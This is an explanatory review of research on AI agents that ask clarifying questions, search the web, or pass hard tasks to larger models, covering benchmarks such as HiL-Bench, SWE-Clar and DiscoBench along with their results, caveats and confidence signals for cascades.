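According to Scale Labs, all models run in SWE-agent with the same tools and step limits, and are told in the prompt that a knowledgeable person is available. But Fable 5.2 ran at medium reasoning effort and Kimi K3.1 Pro at maximum, and the coding agent Devin ran in its own harness. Devin's result may also cover only the 200 public tasks, because its score and margin of error fit 200 tasks better than 300.

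More seriously, several older models now score much higher than they did in the spring. The table lists the models that appear in both the paper's full results and the December ranking.

| Model | Recall, spring | Pass@3, spring | Score, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 29% | 39.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% | 41.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 24% | 38.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 20% | 35.33% |
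| Kimi K2.6 | 29% | 15% | 18.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 9% | 9.67% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 18% | 4% | 4.33% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 12% | 7% | 6.33% |

The four models that had found the most gaps gained 11 to 15 points, and the three that had found the fewest hardly changed. A more lenient simulated person would produce this pattern, because it would most help agents that ask a lot. Scale may also have corrected faulty tasks or rerun only some of the models. Scale Labs announced a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, the source of the coding tasks, in September 2026, but it announced no change to HiL-Bench in its posts through the end of October.

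The December score of 38.33 is therefore a better baseline than 24. Measured from that baseline, Fable 5.2's score of 77.33 is a gain of 39 points rather than 53. This comparison still assumes that Scale tested both models the same way.

### Why scores rose

Finding slightly more gaps can raise Pass@3 a lot. Under the same rough assumptions as before and the benchmark's average of 3.77 gaps per task, an agent that finds 60% of gaps would pass about 38% of tasks, and one that finds 78% would pass about 78%. So the best models may have doubled Opus 4.6's score by finding less than a third more gaps.

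Better coding ability probably explains part of the rise. Opus 4.6 failed about 20% of the tasks even when it had all the facts, and newer models presumably fail fewer. But coding ability is clearly not enough to do well on HiL-Bench. In October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% and Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2% on the revised SWE-Bench Pro, while on HiL-Bench they score 57% and 62%.

Newer and larger models are also not consistently better at these tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 35.33, below both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.00, below MiniMax M3.1 Flash at 65.67. Each of these scores has a margin of error of about five points, so chance could explain either case. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 47.81, and the larger V4 Pro, at 38.46. Mistral Large 4, one of the newest models in the ranking, only ties with Gemini 3.1 Pro at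 35.33.

Asking for help well also seems to be a separate skill from declining to answer factual questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had a far lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience, but Fable 5.2 scored 27 points higher on HiL-Bench.

Differences in training would explain this uneven pattern better than general progress would. The Qwen experiment showed that a simple reward for good questions works, and Scale published the reward and most of the tasks, so any developer could use them. Several model families also improved suddenly. Claude Opus, for example, rose from 35% with version 4.8 to 57% with version 5. But the ranking doesn't include how developers trained their models, so this explanation is an inference from the scores.

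The other possibility is that some models learned from the benchmark itself. Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks, and a model trained on them might know the missing details without asking. In the extreme case, a model that passed every public task but only 38% of the private ones would score 79%, about the same as Muse Wonder. There is no evidence that this happened, but the overall score can't rule it out.

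Scale Labs' rule is to feature models only the first time their developer encounters the prompts. This can't prevent a developer from training on tasks that are already public, and the ranking includes many successive models from the same companies. A developer could also train a model on similar tasks of its own, which would teach it the format but not the answers.

Exposure to the public tasks is unlikely to explain the whole rise in scores. Scores improved at most major developers, in both the United States and China, and it would be surprising if all of them had trained on the answers. Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 4 were released after the tasks became public and still scored poorly.

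Scale could settle much of this by publishing separate scores for the 100 private tasks. It could also run the new models with nobody to ask, as it did the original ones. A model that still passed far more than 5% of the tasks would have to be getting the missing details from somewhere other than its questions.

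## Building software from incomplete requests (Ambig-SWE and SWE-Clar)

HiL-Bench kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so asking was bound to help. Ambig-SWE and SWE-Clar didn't filter their tasks this way. Each ran agents with no answers, with the answers they got by asking, and with all the details from the start, which gives a better estimate of how much the answers help.

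### Bug reports with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects that human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary without the important details. For example, one summary says that a method fails on a certain kind of input but doesn't name the method. If an agent asks which method it is, the user replies `Header.fromstring`.

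The researchers compared three conditions:

- Full: the agent gets the complete issue and the developers' comments on it, and can't ask questions.
- Hidden: the agent gets only the summary and can't ask questions.
- Interaction: the agent gets the summary and has to question a simulated user, who has the complete issue, the comments and a list of the files to change.

All six models solved more issues when they could ask questions, by up to 74%. This must be a relative gain, such as a rise from 23% to 40%, because even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved no more than about 62% of issues after asking.

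After asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did with full information. The figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. These percentages include issues the models could solve from the summary alone, so they overstate how much of the lost performance the models recovered by asking. For example, if the model that rose from 23% to 40% solved 50% of issues with full information, it would reach 80% of its full performance but recover only 17 of the 27 percentage points it had lost.

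The Interaction condition also gave agents more than the missing details. Its prompt told them that details were missing, and the simulated user could name the files to change, information that even the Full condition lacked. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it obtained file names and 38% of the others. But the model chose when to ask for file names, so the two groups of issues may differ in difficulty.

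*Ambig-SWE* appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, but it tested models from 2024 and 2025. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the best result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the complete issues is 54%, compared with 83% for GPT-5.5. The success rates in *Ambig-SWE* are therefore out of date, but its comparison between conditions is still useful.

### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

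In a second experiment, the agents received either the complete issue or the summary, and could choose whether to ask questions. The experiment used three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The table shows how often each model made the right choice, which was to ask when given the summary and not to ask when given the complete issue. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time.

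| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked for clarification. With encouragement, Llama asked about more than 90% of the issues, whether or not they were missing information. Strong encouragement made DeepSeek-V2 ask less often, for no obvious reason. Only Claude Sonnet 4 did well with strong encouragement, asking about 82% of the summarized issues and 3% of the complete ones.

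The task should have been easy because the summaries were short and lacked the code and error messages that bug reports usually contain. But the researchers counted only questions asked in an agent's first three turns, so they may have missed later questions from agents that read the code first.

A separate agent can take over this decision. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) added one that looks for missing details, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on underspecified SWE-bench Verified issues from 61.2% to 69.4%. The system also asked fewer questions on simple tasks.

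### New software for paying clients

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on building new software, where a client's first request leaves much more undecided than a request to fix a bug in an existing program. Its 100 tasks come from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from conversations between clients and freelancers, and the researchers then replaced the clients' accounts and data with synthetic ones. The $4,000 minimum therefore applies to the original jobs, not necessarily to the value of the adapted tasks.

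The agent receives an incomplete request and some starter files. It can inspect the files and ask a simulated client any number of questions, but it can't ask more once it starts coding. Li and colleagues chose this order because real clients may not be available throughout a long project. The original conversations partly support asking early, since on average 69% of the requirements that emerged after the first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation.

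An agent can also get an answer and misunderstand it. To test this, the researchers copy the conversation into two runs once the questioning ends. In one, the agent builds the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers roughly five questions about what the client wants. The runs are separate because these questions could reveal requirements. For example, asking which cancellations qualify for a refund would tell the agent that the software needs a refund rule.

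GPT-5.6 Luna simulates the client, and a second copy of the model checks each reply before it goes to the agent. The checker flagged 561 of 4,418 replies for revision, and 46% of those went from wrong to right.

### What the answers were worth

The researchers ran two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, on all 100 tasks in three conditions. The tasks have 512 requirements in total, and a task passes only if the software meets every requirement for that task.

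| Model | Information | Tasks passed | Requirements met | Score on questions about requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No interaction | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | After asking | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | All requirements given | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No interaction | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | After asking | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
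| GLM-5.3 Flash | All requirements given | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

Asking raised Luna's pass rate by 43 points (95% interval 33 to 53) and GLM-5.3 Flash's by 34 points (25 to 43). It closed 62% of the gap between no interaction and full information for Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The all-or-nothing scoring magnifies some of these differences. For example, giving Luna full information instead of having it ask raised the share of requirements it met by about 10 points, but raised its pass rate by 26.

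Luna passes 91% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro v2, according to *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026), so its 6% without interaction doesn't mean that it is bad at coding. The low score is probably due in part to the acceptance tests, which call the software in a fixed way and require particular inputs and outputs that an agent may have no way of guessing. The prompt tells agents to ask about exactly these details. A real client might accept a program that did the right thing under a different name, or ask for a quick correction. The 43 points therefore partly measure the value of learning what the tests require.

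Agents that asked questions did worse than agents given full information, mainly because they stopped asking too early. The nine models in the main test could ask unlimited questions, but when they ended the conversation, they had obtained complete details of only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, on average. They rarely misunderstood what they had been told, giving wrong answers about only 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

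### Asking compared with a larger model

All nine models took the test with questions allowed. The cost covers the agent's own questioning and coding, but not the client's time.

| Model | Tasks passed | Score on questions about requirements | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
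| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

Replacing Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol added 8 points at 19 times the cost, and replacing it with Astra added 18 points at 52 times the cost. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with GLM-5.3 added 15 points. Each gain is less than half of what the smaller model gained by asking questions.

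Astra also passed fewer tasks after asking (67%) than Luna did with all the requirements (75%). With only 100 tasks, chance could explain the eight-point difference. Still, the result suggests that a cheap model with complete requirements can do about as well as the best model tested when that model has to ask for missing ones. The result doesn't show that asking can replace a larger model, because Luna didn't get the complete requirements by asking.

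Li and colleagues didn't run the larger models without interaction, so the most important comparison is missing. If Astra couldn't ask questions, it would have to pass more than 49% of the tasks to beat Luna with questions through scale alone. That seems unlikely if the tests depend on details nobody could guess, but a stronger model might infer more from the starter files.

The larger models were not run with all the requirements either, so it is unclear how much of Astra's lead over Luna comes from better coding and how much from better questions. Better questions probably explain some of it, since Astra obtained complete details of 249 hidden requirements, compared with 201 for Luna.

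### Why the correlation doesn't show cause

Across the nine models, the score on questions about requirements and the share of tasks passed have a correlation of 0.89. A more capable model is likely to be better at both, even if neither skill affects the other, so the correlation doesn't show that models build better software because they understand the client better. There are also exceptions, such as GLM-5.3 Flash, which explained the requirements slightly better than Luna but passed ten fewer tasks.

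The same problem arises within each model. The software met 86–91% of the requirements that a model explained correctly and 34–68% of those it explained incorrectly, but a complicated requirement may be harder both to explain and to build. The explanation and the code also didn't always match. In one task, Luna correctly explained that malformed data should cause an error, then wrote code that turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty list. In another, it didn't mention what should happen when a filter finds no matches, but its code handled that case correctly.

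Comparing the three conditions gives much better evidence of cause, because the model and the tasks stay the same while the information changes. The comparison shows that more information leads to more working software, but not that differences in questioning explain why one model beats another.

### Which questions help

Li and colleagues measured how much agents learned, but not which questions were most useful. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in *Asking What Matters* by removing different kinds of detail from SWE-bench Verified issues. Across 700 altered issues, one coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error, such as the error message, were most strongly associated with success, followed by details of how to implement the fix. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative. The researchers also argue that the details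 people most often leave out aren't the most useful ones, but their text and table are inconsistent about which details those are.

A useful question must also be one the user can answer. Someone reporting a bug can usually share a screenshot or say which version they use, but may know nothing about the program's internal state. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the original issue contained the answer.

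They then trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions. Its reward is the average of four scores, for questions that

- don't ask for something the request already says,
- are specific to the issue and don't repeat one another,
- are answerable, and
- concern the kinds of detail most associated with success.

A set of questions that fails an early check gets no reward, so the model can't earn points with easy but useless questions. The reward doesn't depend on whether the issue gets solved, because running a coding agent for every training example would take too much computation.

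The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 issues, with the same coding agent each time.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete issue given | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered 75% of the performance lost to the missing details. It led GPT-5 by only three issues, so the two were about equal, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. A small model trained to ask questions can therefore match a much larger one at getting missing details. The experiment didn't test whether a larger coding agent would have needed the answers less.

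It is less clear why the training worked. Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate was only 24.4%, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues take as evidence that unanswerable questions do harm. But GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable just as rarely, and they raised the success rate by seven points. The version trained without this reward asked about half as many questions as GPT-5 nano, which may partly explain the difference.

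*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether a question is worth asking by testing whether the answer would change what the program does. The system proposes a question with two plausible answers, writes three programs for each, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups reliably produce different results. This applies the idea that information has value only when it could change what the agent does.

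The method improved the agent's questions much more than its software. With GPT-5.5, the agent asked 37% of the necessary questions, up from 15% when the model was only prompted to ask when needed. The share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6% with GPT-5.5, and from 56.1% to 57.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These were short programming problems, where models may often guess the missing detail correctly. The agent was not also tested with all the details provided, so the results can't show how much better the programs could have been.

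All these studies rely on simulated users, and most deliberately removed details from the requests. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what 163 real requests had left unstated. Six models in three harnesses solved 31.5% of them on average. A missed requirement was the main cause of failure in 24.5–46% of all runs, depending on the model and harness. Agents most often missed details of interfaces, code structure and data.

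Asking might not have prevented those failures. The agents had nobody to ask, and the researchers worked out the unstated requirements partly from the developers' eventual solution, so the person who wrote the request may not have known them. The method also attributes each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, which makes requirements look more important than later stages.

### When to ask

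The same answer can help less if it arrives after the agent has built on a wrong assumption. To measure this, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at set points instead of letting them ask, which separates the effect of timing from the effect of question quality. Each point was a percentage of the number of steps the agent took with full information.

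The table shows Pass@3 (success in at least one of three runs) on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests coding. "Goal" means the agent didn't know exactly what to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data to use.

| Missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tools | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
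| Input, tools | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, coding | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, coding | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through hardly helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information arriving after the midpoint is worse than none, but in the coding tasks, even getting it at the 90% point was better than never getting it. This may be because code is easy to revise. An agent on the wrong track may also take more steps than it would with full information, so the 90% point could come well before the end of its run. The coding figures are rough, though. They come from only 18 tasks, and agents that learned the input at the 10% point did better than agents that knew it from the start.

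Li and colleagues found that agents did much better when they asked all their questions before coding. Luna passed 49% of the tasks this way, but only 26% when it could alternate between asking and coding. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the rates were 39% and 13%. The agents that could keep asking also understood the requirements less well at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents confused new answers with their earlier assumptions. Agents may instead ask more thoroughly in a separate questioning phase, and put questions off when they can ask later. The paper doesn't report the number of questions in each condition, which would help to settle this.

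Agents don't reliably ask early when they can choose when to ask. Gulati and colleagues ran three models on underspecified versions of seven office tasks, with 100 sessions per model, and let them ask at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so asking more often didn't make up for other differences between the models.

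## Search agents that must choose between searching and asking (DiscoBench)

A search agent often gets no warning that it has built on a wrong assumption, whereas a coding agent may find out when a test fails. The search agent works through a chain of web searches, using the result of one to write the next. Suppose it is asked where a company's founder was born, and the description of the company fits two companies. If the agent picks the wrong one, its searches for the founder and the birthplace still succeed, but its final answer is wrong.

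In June 2026, researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University released DiscoBench, which tests whether agents prevent such errors by asking the user. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, describe its 211 tasks, most of them in Chinese. Each task is a series of checkpoints, of which one to three are ambiguous, making 463 ambiguous points in all. They are of four types:

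- Entity (38%): the description fits several people, companies or works.
- Factual error (27%): the question contains a false detail, such as an invented nickname for a country.
- Version (24%): the answer depends on a date or version that the question leaves out.
- Criteria (11%): the question fits more than one ranking, such as the top three beer festivals in China or in the world.

At each checkpoint, the agent can search, ask the user or answer. Gemini 3 Flash simulates the user and gives a prepared clue if the agent's question targets the ambiguity. A wrong answer ends the run, but the agent can continue after a lucky guess.

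### One task, step by step

One task starts from a game by the Chinese studio Pathea Games that won the bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards. The researchers made the question ambiguous by saying only that the game "won an award".

1. Which Pathea game won an award? *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock* both did. If the agent asks, the user recalls the bronze prize, and another search leads to *Sandrock*.
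2. Which game is it a sequel to, and who published that game? This checkpoint is unambiguous, and a search leads to the company ZQ Game.
3. Which ZQ Game title won an award? Three did. The user recalls a 2012 list of the ten most anticipated web games, which points to *Jingtian Zhanshen Online*.
4. When did the acquisition of that game's first licensed agents become certain? The answer is 26 June 2013.

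An agent that picked at random at both ambiguous points would pass them one time in six. But the full question also includes the detail that the Pathea game is a sequel. That fits *Sandrock* and not *Portia*, the first game in the series, so an agent that read ahead could choose correctly without asking. If other tasks contain similar hints, guessing will succeed more often than picking at random would.

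### The effect of a warning

The standard prompt told agents to ask if searching didn't give them enough information to settle on one answer. A second version also warned them that the questions were often deliberately vague and that finding two or more matching candidates was a reason to ask. The table shows the share of tasks completed by each of the five models that the researchers also tested on the original, unambiguous questions.

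| Model | Ambiguous | Ambiguous, with warning | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5% | 38.9% | 74.4% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 16.1% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1% | 15.2% | 42.9% |

Doubao had the highest accuracy without a warning of the eleven models tested, at 43.1%. Removing the ambiguity from the questions raised accuracy by 26.8 to 40.2 percentage points. MiniMax, one of the weakest models, did as well on clear questions as the best model did on ambiguous ones.

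The warning made agents much better at spotting ambiguity, but only slightly better at finishing tasks. Across the ten models with results for both prompts, average detection F1 rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, while average accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. Like Ask-F1, detection F1 combines the precision and recall of the agents' questions. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions after the warning, and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

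A small gain makes sense because agents that didn't ask still passed more than half of the ambiguous points, so many of the extra questions went to points they would have passed anyway. An agent also has to pass every checkpoint, and even with the warning no model averaged more than 1.4 questions per task, while tasks averaged 2.2 ambiguous points. Some of that shortfall comes from runs that ended early.

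### Can more searching replace asking?

To see whether using extra computation to search more helps, Tao and colleagues compared what nine models did at the 146 ambiguous points that all of them reached. The agents passed 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed after three searches or fewer, and 51.9% when they guessed after more than three.

As on HiL-Bench, these differences compound. An agent that passes 93.4% of ambiguous points would pass three in a row about 81% of the time, compared with about 18% for an agent that passes 56.5%.

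Tao and colleagues conclude that repeated searching often does worse than guessing directly. The evidence for this is weak. There were roughly 410 guesses after few searches and 460 after many, so chance could explain a 4.6-point gap. The agents also chose how much to search, and they probably searched longer at harder points. We can't tell from the figures how an agent that searched five times would have done if it had stopped after two.

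They do give some reason to doubt that extra searching helps much. MiMo V2.5 Pro asked at 29.5% of the 146 points and GLM-5.1 at 28.1%. MiMo guessed after more than three searches at 51% of the points, compared with 31% for GLM, but their overall pass rates were 62% and 63%. The models differ, but they faced the same points, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result.

The gap of about 40 points between asking and guessing is too large to be chance, but it may be inflated because agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mostly when a search had turned up two clear candidates that a single clue could separate. The results on unambiguous questions are better evidence that missing details cause many of the failures, because there the researchers, not the agents, decided who got the details. The researchers don't report how agents do on the ambiguous questions when they can search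 but not ask. They did test agents that could ask but not search, and Doubao's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 2.4%, so asking clearly can't replace searching on these tasks.

Using extra computation for reasoning did help. When the researchers raised Doubao's reasoning effort from medium to high, it recognized 47% of ambiguous points instead of 37%. Part of the benefit of more computation therefore came from better use of questions.

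### Experiments that control who can ask

In *InteractComp*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did run agents with search alone. Each of their 210 questions describes an obscure answer using only features it shares with a famous one. For example, a team sport in which players hit a fast projectile and opponents try to intercept it sounds like baseball, but the answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport. The simulated user replies only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The table gives GPT-5's accuracy and the average accuracy of the eight models tested in every condition.

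| Condition | GPT-5 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Search only | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Asking only | 25.2% | 13.8% |
| Search and asking | 13.7% | 9.3% |
| All details given | 67.9% | 61.6% |

Six of the eight models did better when they could only ask than when they could only search. No model did better with both tools than with asking alone, probably because the models searched instead of asking. When GLM-4.5 had both tools, for instance, it asked in only 0.25% of its turns and was half as accurate as when it could only ask.

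Search was bound to do badly here, though, because the selection of questions favours asking, as it does in HiL-Bench's coding tasks. The researchers checked by hand that the first pages of Google results didn't settle any of the questions, and they revised questions that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking the user.

On a sample of 50 questions, Deng and colleagues also compared giving agents more turns with forcing them to ask. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 turns increased GPT-5's score from 14% to 20%, a difference of three questions. Requiring it to ask many questions before answering raised its score to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored at most 8% when free to choose whether to ask and at most 18% when forced to. GPT-4o-mini didn't benefit at all, which suggests that asking more questions helps only if the model can work out what to ask.

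The gain looks smaller on everyday searches. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 518 real queries from the Chinese search engine Baidu and removed details such as dates, places and criteria. A model had to ask a fixed number of questions about every query, so it couldn't ask only about the easy ones. Another model rewrote each query using the replies, and the same search agent then ran it.

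The score is the share of important facts recovered, out of those found with the complete query. It rose from 19.4 with no questions to between 22.5 and 26.5 with one, depending on which model asked, and reached at most 28.3 with three. With one question per query, 60–70% of the questions received the reply "unknown" because the complete query didn't contain the requested information. Models asked about location especially often, and more than three-quarters of those questions yielded no information.

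The size of this modest gain depends on which model does the scoring. A question from GPT-5.2 raised the score by 7.0 points with Baidu's own model, ERNIE, as judge, but by only 2.1 points with a GPT judge and 2.4 with a Claude judge. Two runs of a search agent rarely find exactly the same facts, so the best achievable score is probably well below 100. Huang and colleagues don't report a repeat run of the complete queries, so it is unclear how much of the loss the questions recovered.

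In the DiscoBench task above, searching can find the two Pathea games and what each won, but not which one the user meant. More searching can therefore replace asking only when the rest of the question contains a hint or the user probably meant the better-known candidate.

### Learning when to search

An agent also has to decide whether to search, since it may be able to answer from memory. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, trained small models to make this decision. They first trained a model to answer questions both from memory and with a search tool. They then had it answer each training question several times from memory, and rewarded it for correctly predicting whether at least half of those attempts would be right. In use, the model makes this prediction first and searches only if it predicts that it would fail.

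The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven sets of factual questions. The researchers separately trained the models that never or always search.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.1% | 38.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.6% | 40.7% | 39.0% |

Letting each model decide whether to search lowered its accuracy by about two points compared with always searching, but reduced the number of searches by 34–38%.

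The figures also allow a rough version of a random-asking control, with searches in place of questions. A model that skipped the same share of searches at random should score between the models that never search and those that always do, at about 33% for Qwen and 37% for Llama. The trained models scored two to three percentage points higher, so their decisions about when to search did reflect their own limits to some extent, but far from reliably. When Qwen chose not to search, its answer from memory was right only 45% of the time.

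A simple penalty for each search worked less well. Qwen searched even less often, but its accuracy fell to 33.2%. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAAS* that a fixed penalty eventually made training collapse, as the model stopped making searches it needed. They instead compared attempts with and without search throughout training. Their method penalizes every search if the model can answer from memory, but if the model needs to search, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest used in a successful attempt. The penalty applies only to correct answers and starts only after the model has learned to search well.

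With this training, Qwen2.5 7B got 48.7% of questions right using 0.97 searches per question. HiPRAG, a rival method whose model searched even for questions it could answer from memory, got 49.8% with 2.19 searches. On the 3B model, the new method was more accurate than HiPRAG (45.8% compared with 43.6%) and used fewer searches (1.13 compared with 1.89). With the new method, the 7B model still searched for close to half of the questions it could have answered from memory.

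Access to search mattered much more than model size in these tests. Without search, accuracy rose from 23.1% with the 3B model to 29.1% with the 7B model, far below the 45.8% that the 3B model reached with selective search. The models without search had no extra training, which exaggerates the difference. But in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where both versions of Qwen were trained, search still added 15 points. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) similarly found that, on questions about images, a 7B model trained to search on demand performed about as well as a 32B model that always retrieved documents. The smaller model had also learned to write better queries, so deciding when to search explains only part of that result.

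Most of these models choose only between memory and search. Lin and colleagues' Qwen model always chose to search when given questions that nobody can answer, and the researchers counted this as the right decision because the model couldn't decline. *KbSD* (2026) adds a third choice by training a model to abstain when neither its memory nor the search results are reliable.

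## Small models that pass hard tasks to larger ones

When an agent asks a person, the reply can contain facts that no model could have worked out. A larger model usually has the same information as a small one and is just better at using it. Scaling up is therefore a direct alternative to having a small model recognize its limits, since a developer could run the larger model on every task. The small model's advantage is that it costs less to run.

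In the usual design, called a cascade, the small model attempts every task. The harness reads a confidence signal from each attempt and accepts the result if confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it passes the task to the larger model, which normally starts from scratch.

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per task and solves 70 of 100 tasks, while the large one costs 10 units and solves 85. The small model attempts all 100 and keeps its answers to the 60 it is most confident about, of which 55 are correct. It passes the other 40 tasks to the large model, which solves 28.

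| Policy | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 70 | 100 |
| Passing on 40 at random | 76 | 500 |
| Passing on the 40 least confident | 83 | 500 |
| Large model alone | 85 | 1,000 |

The pair solves two fewer tasks than the large model at half the cost. If the 40 tasks passed on were chosen at random, the small model would solve 42 of the 60 it kept and the large model would solve 34 of the other 40, for a total of 76. The pair solves 13 more tasks than the small model alone, so six of those come from using the large model at all and seven from choosing well which tasks to pass on. A random policy could also skip the small model's attempt on the tasks it passes on. It could then pass on 44 tasks for the same cost of 500 and solve about 77, which slightly narrows the pair's advantage.

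### Which signal to read

Cascades use four main kinds of signal:

- Token probabilities show how likely the model considered the words it wrote. They cost almost nothing, but not every provider reveals them.
- Agreement between samples requires the small model to answer several times, and measures how far the answers differ in meaning.
- Stated confidence is the model's own report of how sure it is.
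- A trained predictor learns from past attempts, labelled right or wrong, to recognize likely failures.

The best signal for when to pass a task to a larger model varies between settings. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 1B and 12B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Agreement among ten answers separated the small model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for token probabilities. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for an agent choosing actions in a simulated household, where token probabilities reached 0.68–0.71 and three measures of agreement stayed below 0.6.

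The evidence on stated confidence conflicts even more. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that stated confidence looked well calibrated only because it stayed close to the model's average accuracy, and that scores barely correlated between slightly different versions of a prompt. But in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, stated confidence reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 on 100 trivia questions, well ahead of agreement with three further answers (0.77 and 0.79). Agreement misses errors that a model repeats, and in that test all three further answers matched the wrong answer in six of the 17 errors.

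*Confident or Seek Stronger* (2025) compared eight signals for deciding when a small model should pass a task to a larger one, using 14 datasets. Trained predictors and token probabilities did better than stated confidence, according to a survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) favours plain token probabilities, arguing that training a predictor may not be worth the effort. But token probabilities can also fail. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), right and wrong answers had the same near-zero token entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is about each word, so no threshold could separate them.

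A high AUROC may also mean only that the signal tracks how hard a question looks. On artificial arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues used agreement between the model's answers as the signal and got AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, which needs no model, did about as well, with 0.84 and 0.83. On GSM8K, the number of steps in the reference solution gave only 0.65, so there the model's answers contained information about its own limits.

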